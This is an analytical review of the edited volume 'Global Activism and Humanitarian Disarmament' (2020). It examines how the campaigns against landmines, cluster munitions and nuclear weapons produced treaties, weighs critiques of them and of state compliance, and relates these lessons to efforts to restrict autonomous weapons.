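# "Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament" (2020): what campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons teach about restricting military AI

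## The book and the campaigns it studies

*Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament* (2020) collects eight scholarly chapters about the activists, aid agencies and diplomats who have persuaded governments to ban or restrict particular weapons. Its editors are Matthew Breay Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University; Sarah Njeri, then at King's College London and now at SOAS University of London; and Taylor Benjamin-Britton, who has taught international relations at Temple and Lehigh universities. Palgrave Macmillan published the book in November 2019. Jody Williams wrote the foreword. She coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

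"Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament" (2020) examines how small states and campaigners with few soldiers and little money obtained treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. It also examines why some weapons attract a ban and a stigma and others do not. Stigma here means disapproval strong enough to harm a state that uses, makes or sells the weapon, even if that state has not joined the ban. The editors write in their introduction that the same campaigners now want to ban autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The book, though mostly about older weapons, has therefore become a source of precedents for restricting military AI.

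### What makes disarmament humanitarian

Humanitarian disarmament restricts weapons because of the harm they do to people and the environment, through treaties that ban them and require help for victims. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, highlights three features of this approach: its purpose of protecting people, its inclusive negotiations, and its mix of preventive and remedial rules. The remedial rules, which lawyers call positive obligations, are duties to act, such as clearing contaminated land and caring for survivors. They are one reason aid agencies joined these campaigns alongside peace groups.

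Cold War-style arms control starts from a different worry, that an imbalance between rivals will cause an arms race or tempt one side to strike first. The states that own the weapons negotiate matching limits and inspect each other's arsenals. New START, for instance, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and no other country had a vote on the number. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. No binding limits now apply to the two strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, as the president of the UN General Assembly pointed out in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

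The two approaches also differ over reciprocity. A state that joins the landmine ban gives up its mines whatever its neighbours do. Armenia, which has still not joined, thinks in terms of balance. An Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention document (2025) that collects the views of non-members quotes Armenia as saying in 1997 that it supported the ban but would join only if others in its region committed themselves to the same degree.

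The idea of restricting weapons on humanitarian grounds is much older than the movement. *The Humanitarian Disarmament Movement*, the book's first chapter, cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. In the 1990s, new groups began pushing for such rules and negotiating them in new forums.

### The four treaties

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Members must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and assist victims. Delegates adopted the text in Oslo, governments signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026). The treaty had reached 166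 members before five European states left in 2025 and 2026. Lebanon then joined, and DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026) puts membership at 162. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters small bomblets over a wide area. Many of them fail to explode and lie on the ground until a child or a farmer disturbs them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions follows the pattern of the landmine treaty. It bans these weapons and imposes similar duties to clear them and assist victims. Delegates adopted it in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. The aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion (2026) counts 112 states parties and 12 states that have signed but not yet ratified. The United States, Russia, China,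 India and Israel have not joined. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaign's own yearbook, lists 17 countries that still make the weapon or reserve the right to. They include Brazil, Greece and South Korea, so the resistance goes well beyond the great powers.

The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty is the only one of the four treaties that regulates arms sales instead of banning a weapon. A government must refuse to export conventional arms if it knows the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, and must weigh the risk of serious abuses before approving any other export. Diplomats negotiated the treaty at UN headquarters in New York. More than 110 states belong, including China, which joined in 2020. Russia and India have stayed out, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Campaigners still treat it as part of humanitarian disarmament. *Looking Ahead*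 (Fruet, 2026), a preview of the year's humanitarian disarmament meetings, includes it with the cluster munitions and nuclear weapons treaties.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or TPNW, forbids states to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats negotiated it in New York as well, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away. It took effect in 2021 and has 75 states parties and 26 further signatories, by allAfrica's count. All nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) remain outside, as do the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The members have not moderated their position to win these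 states over, and their first review conference closed on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

The landmine ban has 162 member states, the cluster munitions ban 112 and the nuclear weapons ban 75. This is probably partly because the newer treaties have had less time to gain members. But membership is also lower for the weapons that the strongest military powers and their allies value more, as a sceptic of such campaigns would expect.

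### Consensus forums and stand-alone processes

States usually negotiate limits on non-nuclear weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Defenders of the rule reasonably argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations and ensures that they consent to any agreement. But it also lets the state least willing to give up a weapon set the pace for everyone else.

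Both the landmine ban and the cluster munitions ban grew out of frustration with this forum. In May 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to prohibit them. That October Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back before the end of 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated, which they did. Diplomats call this the Ottawa Process. The Oslo Process followed the same pattern a decade later. When a CCW conference in November 2006 failed to agree on negotiating a treaty against cluster munitions, Norway announced its own talks, which produced a convention in eighteen months.

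A stand-alone process of this kind brings together states that already want a ban. They can vote if talks stall, so no single government can weaken the text by threatening to block it. The rules at both final conferences, in Oslo and Dublin, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. But the treaty does not bind holdout states, which stay outside the ban and are usually major users or producers of the weapon. Supporters are counting on stigma to influence these states anyway, and much of the debate over the book's subject is about whether it will.

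The other two treaties, on the arms trade and nuclear weapons, went through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Negotiators had tried to finish the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the draft in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. States negotiated the nuclear ban from the start in a conference that allowed voting. States can therefore leave a consensus forum without leaving the UN. This matters for autonomous weapons, which are still before the CCW. The Harvard clinic accuses Russia of abusing the consensus rule there to prevent a treaty.

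### The eight chapters

After their introduction, Bolton, Njeri and Benjamin-Britton arrange the other seven chapters in three parts.

- Introduction
  - 1. The humanitarian disarmament movement, an assessment and review (Taylor Benjamin-Britton, Matthew Bolton and Sarah Njeri)
- Part I, Emergence of Norms
  - 2. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, and the politics of killer robots (Matthew Bolton and Cayman Mitchell)
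  - 3. Advocacy for positive obligations in the TPNW (Matthew Bolton and Elizabeth Minor)
  - 4. Religious advocacy for the TPNW (Emily Welty, with Gabrielle Chalk)
- Part II, Challenges in Diffusing and Implementing Norms
  - 5. The United States and the Convention on Cluster Munitions (Taylor Benjamin-Britton)
  - 6. UN mine action programmes in Somaliland (Sarah Njeri)
- Part III, The Wider Context
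  - 7. Humanitarian disarmament and general and complete disarmament, the older UN aim of reducing all armed forces and weapons together (Dan Plesch and Kevin Miletic)
  - 8. Inclusion and exclusion in disarmament forums (Elizabeth Minor)

Only chapter 2 concerns autonomous weapons. In the landmine chapter, Njeri studies mine clearance in Somaliland rather than the famous campaign against landmines. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has won almost no recognition since. Nuclear weapons get the fullest treatment, with two chapters on a treaty that was barely two years old when the book came out. Most of the book's evidence therefore applies to AI only by analogy, and much of it concerns how treaties came about, with less about their effects.

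Several contributors also took part in the events they describe. Bolton worked on UN advocacy for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the nuclear ban. Minor is now head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Palgrave Macmillan's description of the book acknowledges this involvement, calling the contributors "scholars and practitioners". Insiders know things that outsiders couldn't learn from the documents, such as who drafted a clause or which argument persuaded a delegation. They also have a stake in concluding that campaigning works, so their accounts need checking against evidence from people without that stake.

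### A network and a community of practice

Bolton, Njeri and Benjamin-Britton (2019), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Movement*, describe the movement as a loose coalition of small and medium-sized states, humanitarian agencies and advocacy groups. They apply two ideas from social science to it. The first is the transnational advocacy network, a term the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink made standard in 1998. It refers to people in different countries who share values and trade information to change what governments do. Such a network can include officials, so a sympathetic diplomat in Oslo and a mine survivors' group in Cambodia may belong to the same one. Campaigners who fail to persuade their own government can seek pressure on it from abroad.

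The second idea is the community of practice, a group whose members learn a craft by doing it together. It explains why the campaigns look so alike, which shared values alone would not. The same people move from one weapon to the next and take their methods with them, including survivor testimony, annual monitoring reports and treaty language. The Harvard clinic gives a legal example: the victim assistance duties in the cluster munitions treaty have shaped how people understand similar duties in other treaties. If this description is right, the campaign on autonomous weapons starts with a tested set of habits. It is less clear whether habits learned on weapons with visible victims suit a technology that campaigners hope to stop early.

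### Who disagrees, and about what

The editors remark that disarmament has long been "a dirty word" in the study of international relations. Supporters of the humanitarian approach see it as a way past a stalled arms control system, and recent events have helped their case. New START has ended, and the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to close without an agreed outcome. Supporters argue that if the great powers cannot agree even with one another, other states lose little by going ahead without them.

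Some critics also want fewer weapons but doubt the campaigns' method. They call it piecemeal, because it targets one weapon at a time and leaves the rest of the arsenal alone, and depoliticising, because it turns questions about power and war into technical problems of relief. Neil Cooper, a scholar of peace and conflict, argued in a 2011 article that campaigns which brand a few weapons as inhumane can make the remaining ones look respectable. The editors cite the article in their introduction, and Bolton and Njeri later wrote a book with Cooper, *Disarmament in an Age of Militarism*.

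Defenders of military necessity reject the bans themselves. They argue that a weapon that helps an army hold a border saves lives on its own side, and that a state only weakens itself by giving up the weapon while its enemy keeps it. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty in 1997 after failing to win an exception for the mines that protect South Korea. The five countries that recently left the treaty cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Campaigners have begun to answer with military arguments too, and the Harvard clinic suggests telling governments that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument works only if the enemy joins the ban or, while staying outside it, comes to feel the stigma it creates.

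## The case that small states and campaigners can get weapons banned

Supporters of humanitarian disarmament believe that small states and campaigners can obtain a ban even when the strongest military powers oppose it. Their argument is a chain of causes, in which each step makes the next one possible:

1. Describe the weapon by what it does to civilians. Aid agencies, doctors and governments with small armies can then join a discussion that used to belong to military experts.
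2. Gather evidence in the field, so that the weapon's owners have to answer facts about injuries and contaminated land.
3. Form one coalition with governments that already want a ban. Campaigners bring knowledge and publicity, and governments can host conferences and negotiate law.
4. Leave the forum where opponents hold a veto.
5. Write a clear prohibition, without loopholes for supposedly safer models.
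6. Let stigma work on the states that stay outside.

The campaign against cluster munitions is a good test of this because its leaders could copy the landmine campaign and because a detailed history of it exists. Borrie (2009) wrote that history, *Unacceptable Harm*, for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, using more than 90 interviews. He describes himself as a relative insider, and Norway, which started the treaty talks, paid for the work. But he is frank about luck and about the treaty's weaknesses.

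### How campaigners won the cluster munitions ban

An earlier attempt to restrict cluster weapons failed. Sweden and other states proposed it in 1974, mainly because of the harm bomblets did to soldiers during an attack, which was hard to document. American aircraft had already dropped huge quantities on South-East Asia, but the public learned of the harm to civilians from a few eyewitnesses, whose accounts governments could easily dismiss. By the 2000s campaigners had better evidence and focused instead on unexploded bomblets, which went on killing civilians after a war.

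Norway adopted this view after testing its own modern stockpile. Producers usually defended cluster munitions by promising a low failure rate, such as 1 percent, but a Norwegian official told Borrie that this figure "doesn't mean anything" on the ground. Even at that rate, a barrage of a hundred French Ogre shells, each holding 63 bomblets, would leave about 63 unexploded bomblets behind. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 made the issue urgent, and the Oslo Process began a few months later.

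The governments that met in Oslo in February 2007 promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without saying which ones those were. Some wanted to ban the whole category and others hoped to keep the models they owned, and the vague phrase kept them all in the talks while evidence accumulated. It also shifted the burden of proof to owners, who had previously been able to assert that their weapons were acceptable and leave critics to show otherwise. An owner who wanted an exemption now had to show that its model did not cause unacceptable harm. This suited the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of organisations with differing views, because its members could demand evidence without first agreeing on where to draw the line.

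The most important model was the M-85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device meant to destroy it if it failed to explode on impact. In December 2007 Ove Dullum, a Norwegian government defence scientist, and co-authors from campaign organisations presented a study of its reliability. Borrie judges that the study ended the idea that self-destruct devices could solve the problem of unexploded bomblets. Some diplomats and soldiers complained about the sample size and said the war in Lebanon was not typical, but he reports that they never produced a persuasive counter-argument.

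Britain owned M-85s and wanted to keep them. Two British groups, Landmine Action and Oxfam GB, courted members of both houses of Parliament and in January 2008 lobbied three ministers over breakfast. They learned that the government wanted to join the treaty, despite its tough line in the talks. Shortly before the final conference, they commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 adults, in which almost 80 percent wanted Britain to support a ban. On 19 May, as the conference opened in Dublin, *The Times* printed a letter from retired generals, suggested by Simon Conway of Landmine Action, urging Britain to give up its remaining stocks. Two days later Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office announced that he had told his negotiators to work intensively for a ban, and Britain agreed to give up the M-85 before the conference ended. The timing helped, because Brown's party was about to lose a by-election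 in a seat it had held comfortably and he needed a success.

The Dublin conference brought together 107 governments and more than 250 campaigners. Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, ran the talks on the definition of a cluster munition. He let campaigners and the Red Cross sit in, and asked each government that wanted an exemption to explain what its weapon would do to civilians. Many of the proposed exemptions were rejected as a result. The final text still exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each one is heavy, seeks out a single target and can disable itself electronically. Article 21 also allows members to fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which the Coalition called a stain on the treaty. The prohibition is broad and fairly clear, but negotiators made concessions to win some of the signatures.

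Borrie argued that the landmine ban had already changed the behaviour of states outside it, since the production, trade and use of anti-personnel mines had largely stopped by 2009. He expected stigma to do the same for cluster munitions. The first test came within three months of the Dublin conference, when Russia and Georgia both used them in their war over South Ossetia. Both denied it, though Georgia later admitted it. The denials suggest that each government expected to lose support abroad for using the weapon, but not enough to deter it.

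### How much the method explains

The best evidence for leaving the consensus forum is that the CCW kept negotiating on cluster munitions and failed. Its members missed their deadline in 2008, failed again in 2009 and gave up in 2011, three years after the Oslo Process had produced its treaty. This comparison shows that states can write a treaty faster without its opponents, but not that the treaty protects more people than a weaker agreement with the main users would have done. Borrie also doubts that the consensus rule was the CCW's main problem. He puts more weight on some governments' refusal to recognise the harm at all, and on military experts who looked for information that confirmed what they already believed.

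He is also cautious about the other causes and declines to rank them. Lobbyists told him that lobbying had been decisive, some diplomats credited their own diplomacy, and participants disagreed about how much the war in Lebanon had mattered. One senior diplomat from the group of states that had sought exemptions called the whole process "a hell of a gamble". Because many of the same people worked on both landmines and cluster munitions, the two campaigns are not independent tests of the method. Success may have depended on those particular people, or on relatively calm relations between the great powers at the time.

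There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. In 2024 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published a series of briefs on past campaigns, based on interviews and discussions with practitioners. In *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024) credit the landmine campaign with inspiring later agreements, including the nuclear ban, but report growing concern that the movement is losing momentum. Their companion brief, *Navigating the Current Realities of Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, describes organisations struggling to survive as funding shrinks and states grow more polarised, and warns that earlier roadmaps may no longer work. Gómez Triana, Kongstad and Marsh (2024) share the concern about momentum in *The Impact of Geopolitical Change on Humanitarian Disarmament*. Steffen Kongstad coordinated part of the Dublin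 negotiations for the conference president, so at least one of the people raising these doubts helped make the method work.

### Why the nuclear ban includes duties to help

Campaigners had meanwhile used much the same method on nuclear weapons. States met in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna in 2013 and 2014 to study what a nuclear explosion does to people. Austria then circulated a Humanitarian Pledge to work for a prohibition, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association, its negotiators aimed to build opposition to the weapons over the long term, and none expected quick disarmament.

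The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed to give its members something to do while nuclear-armed states stayed outside it, and its positive obligations did that. Article 6 requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion. Each member must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards cleaning up contaminated land under its control. Article 7 requires members "in a position to do so" to give technical, material and financial help. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons also has "a responsibility" to assist the countries it harmed.

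Bolton and Minor's chapter 3 is about the advocates who worked for these clauses, including Bolton himself. In March 2017, as negotiations opened, he gave his reasons in the International Disarmament Institute's *The Case for Positive Obligations in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*. He argued that a treaty meant to prevent humanitarian harm should limit the harm already done, and that these obligations would give every member a part in stigmatising the weapons, including members with no nuclear victims of their own.

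Bolton relied heavily on precedent. A 1980 protocol had only encouraged cooperation in removing landmines, but the 1997 treaty made clearance a duty, and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty specified what victims should receive. The wording on victim assistance in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons follows the 2008 text almost phrase for phrase. Bolton also succeeded in getting the duties into the binding articles. He had asked for a duty to promote disarmament education as well, but negotiators mentioned education only in the nonbinding preamble.

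### Who should pay for the damage

The obvious objection is that Article 6 puts the main burden on the countries that were harmed. Kazakhstan, for example, must care for people injured by Soviet tests. Legal scholar Anna Hood's *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it* (2023) traces the argument through the negotiations. Egypt wanted the states that had used or tested the weapons to take responsibility, and Algeria wanted compensation from them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested weapons, called it "inequitable and ineffective" to shift the whole burden to states that had not caused the damage. Switzerland, Sweden, New Zealand and the main campaign groups, including ICAN, disagreed. The division was mostly between poorer and richer countries, though Ghana sided with the richer ones.

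On the second-to-last day, delegations that wanted stronger wording believed that a working group had agreed to give the testing states the "primary" or "fundamental" responsibility. But the text that reached the full conference gave them only "a responsibility", and the delegations' protests did not change it.

Defenders of Article 6 reply that an affected country's own government is best placed to assess needs and coordinate help. They also say that human rights law already makes states responsible for people under their jurisdiction, and that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties work the same way. New Zealand warned that help would be "illusory" if it depended first on the states that had exploded the bombs. A paper from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung adds that Article 7 spreads the burden, since most members can offer some kind of support.

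Hood answers that there are also practical reasons for the testing states to help. Dealing with the damage can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and these states usually have larger budgets. They also often hold the scientific data on their tests, and it is hard to identify the harm without it. She accepts that only an affected country's own government can provide some kinds of help, such as social inclusion, and that a nuclear power could use a clean-up in the Pacific to gain influence there. But phrases such as "in a position to do so" leave other members free to do very little.

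Hood seems right about fairness, and the defenders seem right about what the treaty could deliver. No state that has tested a nuclear weapon has joined, so the clause on such states' responsibility applies to no one, and a rule that gave them the main duty would have bound no one either. Harmed countries must rely on the goodwill of members that did not harm them. With the stronger adjective, the treaty would at least have recorded who caused the damage. That wording might also have given nuclear-armed states another reason not to join, but none was close to joining.

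### What religious groups added

In chapter 4, Welty and Chalk argue that students of diplomacy often overlook religion. In their view, religious leaders can help establish norms because they are prominent in public life and have wide networks of trust. They point out that the TPNW is unique in acknowledging religious leaders in its preamble. ICAN's partners included the World Council of Churches, the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation founded in Japan. But the president of Pax Christi in the Philippines told the researchers that she did not explicitly use faith when dealing with diplomats.

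The Holy See took part in the negotiations as a state, so it could do more than lobby. The Berkley Center's *Harnessing the Power of Faith to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons* reports that the Holy See moved in December 2014 from a strictly conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence to outright condemnation of the weapons. The article's answer to whether papal statements influence world leaders is "That depends." People who were already worried about nuclear weapons paid close attention to them.

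This shows that religious groups were present, organised and welcome, but not that the treaty would have been different without them. The preamble lists religious leaders alongside parliamentarians, academics and survivors of the atomic bombings, which is more an acknowledgement than evidence of influence. Welty is an advocate as well as a scholar, and has delivered a joint statement for 53 faith groups at a UN nuclear meeting, as she recounts in the Berkley Center's *Expansive Love in a Borderless World*. Her strongest point may be about reach, since churches and Buddhist associations have members in many countries with few disarmament organisations.

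### Who takes part in disarmament talks

The supporters' argument assumes that willing states can take part in disarmament meetings. In chapter 8, Minor tests this with data on meetings of 13 disarmament forums from 2010 to 2014, including the CCW, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. She gathered the data with Norwegian funding at Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy. Minor (2016) reports in *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums* that poorer countries were less likely to attend, speak or hold formal roles, and sent smaller delegations when they did attend.

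Women made up about a quarter of government delegates at a typical meeting and gave less than a fifth of the statements, according to Article 36's *Women and multilateral disarmament forums* (2015). Almost half of delegations were entirely male. African and Asia-Pacific delegations had the lowest shares of women. When the CCW discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014, all 17 invited expert speakers in one plenary session were men. The figures are rough because researchers identified women by titles such as "Mrs" on participant lists, and many lists gave no titles, but the gap is far too large to be explained by this imprecision.

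Money partly explains the gap between rich and poor countries. The British delegation to the four-week nuclear review conference of 2015 cost £86,197, or about £4,310 for each of its roughly 20 members. Few poor countries can afford that for one meeting, and some have no permanent mission in Geneva, where many of the talks take place. The campaigners are no more representative. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 86 percent of civil society participants at the first two meetings of TPNW members came from organisations based in North America, Europe or Japan, although 91 percent of the countries that had signed on were in the Global South.

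Minor infers that because the major military powers are over-represented, the status quo gets too much weight and the humanitarian views that most states share get too little. Her clearest evidence is a count in *UN nuclear talks* (Minor, 2016) of which states had spoken at that year's talks by early May. Of the states that relied on nuclear weapons for protection or belonged to a nuclear alliance, 43 percent had spoken, compared with 20 percent of those that had endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge. The nuclear-reliant group gave 29 percent of the national statements, though only 14 percent of states depended on an ally's nuclear weapons.

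Yet that August, states at the same talks voted 68 to 22 to recommend negotiating a ban. The nuclear-armed states had stayed away, so the states that spoke more than their share were mostly allies of the military powers. Their side lost, probably because the meeting could decide by vote and did not need consensus.

Comparing forums does not show that equal participation helps produce bans either. Minor's *Building broad-based initiatives on disarmament and the protection of civilians* (2016) reports that rich and poor countries took part most equally in meetings on landmines, cluster munitions and the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and least equally in the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament. This fits her argument, but the landmine and cluster munitions meetings in her data took place after states had adopted those treaties, so equal attendance in 2012 cannot have caused the 1997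 landmine ban. Poor countries with mined land may attend because the meetings could bring them help. Richard Moyes, her colleague at Article 36, cautioned at the same event that including more developing countries would not necessarily mean more voices for disarmament.

So attendance and outcomes are correlated, but the data don't show that one causes the other. The Dublin conference offers better, though anecdotal, evidence that presence can matter. Survivors of cluster munitions met regularly with delegations that had reservations about a full ban, and Handicap International, the charity that organised them, said it saw positions change from day to day. Smaller barriers also mattered. Borrie recalls that the informal talks on the definition had no French or Spanish interpretation, which made it harder for some of the governments that opposed all exemptions to follow the bargaining over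 them. UN staff eventually arranged lunchtime briefings with interpreters.

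## The case against, and whether bans change what states do

Borrie finished his history in 2009, too early to know whether the cluster munitions ban would influence the states that had refused it. Critics from different political camps doubted that it would. Some believe that countries give up only the weapons they can spare. Others want far fewer weapons of every kind, but think the humanitarian approach is piecemeal or depoliticises disarmament.

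### Do bans bind only the states that can spare the weapon?

Groves and Bromund (2011) made the military case against banning cluster munitions in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They called the treaty unverifiable and unenforceable, and argued that a new rule of war is only an opinion unless all sides accept it. They also expected the ban to hurt civilians, because an army without cluster munitions would attack the same targets with larger single bombs, which do more damage to the surroundings. They added that fighters would have less reason to keep civilians off the battlefield if lawmakers assumed civilians would always be there.

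Groves and Bromund's best point was that well-armed states might again fight each other on traditional battlefields. Campaigners had said that cluster munitions belonged to the Cold War, since insurgents in cities do not drive tanks in columns. Groves and Bromund replied that this was a guess about future wars, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 proved them right. Moczydłowski's *Tipping A Broken Scale*, a legal defence of sending the weapons to Ukraine, cites American data that it took 1.7 cluster shells to kill one enemy soldier, compared with 13.6 ordinary shells. An ordinary shell has to land inside a trench to be effective, while a cluster shell can open above it. Firing fewer shells also reduces wear on the guns, whose barrels last about 1,800 rounds.

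The treaty's members have complied better than the word "unenforceable" suggests. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), no member is confirmed to have used, made or transferred cluster munitions after joining. Forty-two members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. But the record would look much the same if only countries with no need for the weapon had joined. The political scientist Jana von Stein described this problem in a 2005 article that Benjamin-Britton cites in chapter 5. A treaty can seem effective because it constrains its members, or merely because it screens out countries that would have broken it. One way to distinguish these effects is to check whether a country that refused to join changed its conduct anyway.

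### American conduct since 2008

Benjamin-Britton's chapter 5 examines the United States, the most important such country. She accepts that it opposes humanitarian disarmament and has pressed its allies to weaken treaties. But she argues that scholars who look only at ratification and compliance miss smaller changes in policy, and that humanitarian principles were gradually constraining what the United States did.

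The record up to 2016 fits her argument fairly well. On 19 June 2008, three weeks after delegates adopted the treaty in Dublin, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left at most 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, and said the limit "will not be waived". Until that deadline, a senior commander had to approve any use of less reliable models. In 2009 Congress applied the same standard to exports and required buyers to agree not to use the weapons where they knew civilians were present.

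The timing suggests that the Oslo Process influenced Gates, but the Pentagon also had its own reasons. In January 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen had already set a 99 percent reliability goal for new bomblets, citing the unexploded bomblets left in Kosovo. Moczydłowski quotes a claim that these killed more NATO troops after the war than Serb forces had killed during it.

The clearest signs of stigma came in 2016. In May the White House blocked a transfer of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, after reports that American-made ones had wounded civilians in Yemen. In June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a ban on such transfers. Opponents relayed a Pentagon warning that a ban would "stigmatize" the weapons, so the Pentagon itself thought stigma could do damage. In August Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop making them, telling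 investors that the political environment had made it difficult to get foreign sales approved.

The Pentagon reversed the policy in November 2017, a year before the deadline, and let commanders keep using older cluster munitions until better ones were available. In July 2023 President Biden waived the export limit and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. The United States made at least seven such transfers by October 2024, according to Particle News' *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Finds 1200 Civilian Casualties in Ukraine*. Officials apparently still felt they had to justify the decision in humanitarian terms. They said that no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets would fail, and that Ukraine had promised in writing to keep them out of cities.

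American policy has moved further from the treaty since then. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the United States for the first time voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against, and 138 states voted in favour. Three months earlier Israel had signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Bulgaria, one of the countries whose companies would handle them, is a member of the treaty.

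Benjamin-Britton was probably right about the years before 2017, but the trend she described has since reversed. American restraint on cluster munitions lasted while they seemed dispensable and ended when officials thought the United States or an ally needed them, roughly as the treaty's opponents would have predicted. The restraint still had some lasting effects. Textron stopped producing the weapons and did not resume after the policy ended, and the Pentagon has turned to an Israeli supplier.

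The evidence on landmines is more favourable to her. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States, though it never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The country showed this restraint for a long time without a legal duty to do so, but a new policy under President Trump has now put that restraint in doubt.

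### Why states join, and why six exits followed

Benjamin-Britton's doctoral dissertation, *The Politics of Humanitarian Disarmament* (2017), suggests why governments may not stay committed. She studied four states with varying degrees of involvement in the cluster munitions ban and found that governments were most likely to change policy where well-funded, organised campaigners made the issue prominent at home and got the public to press politicians. Governments that joined in this way did so because it served their interests, and they had not necessarily come to believe that the weapon was wrong. Britain's change of position in Dublin, under a prime minister who badly needed a success, looks like an example.

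She thinks these governments still help make the laws of war more humane because, whatever their motives, they bind themselves to a new ban. But a government that joined a treaty for its usefulness can leave once that ends. Lithuania was the first to do so, and its exit from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Lithuania and four other countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty, each six months after filing notice. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) lists the filing dates.

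| State | Joined the Mine Ban Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five departing states cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* says they wanted every available tool against Russian aggression. They may also have worried about their allies. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that their announcements followed suggestions from the United States that it might attach conditions to its defence of NATO members. New members have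 partly made up for the losses. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 parties, and the cluster munitions treaty returned to 112 when Vanuatu joined.

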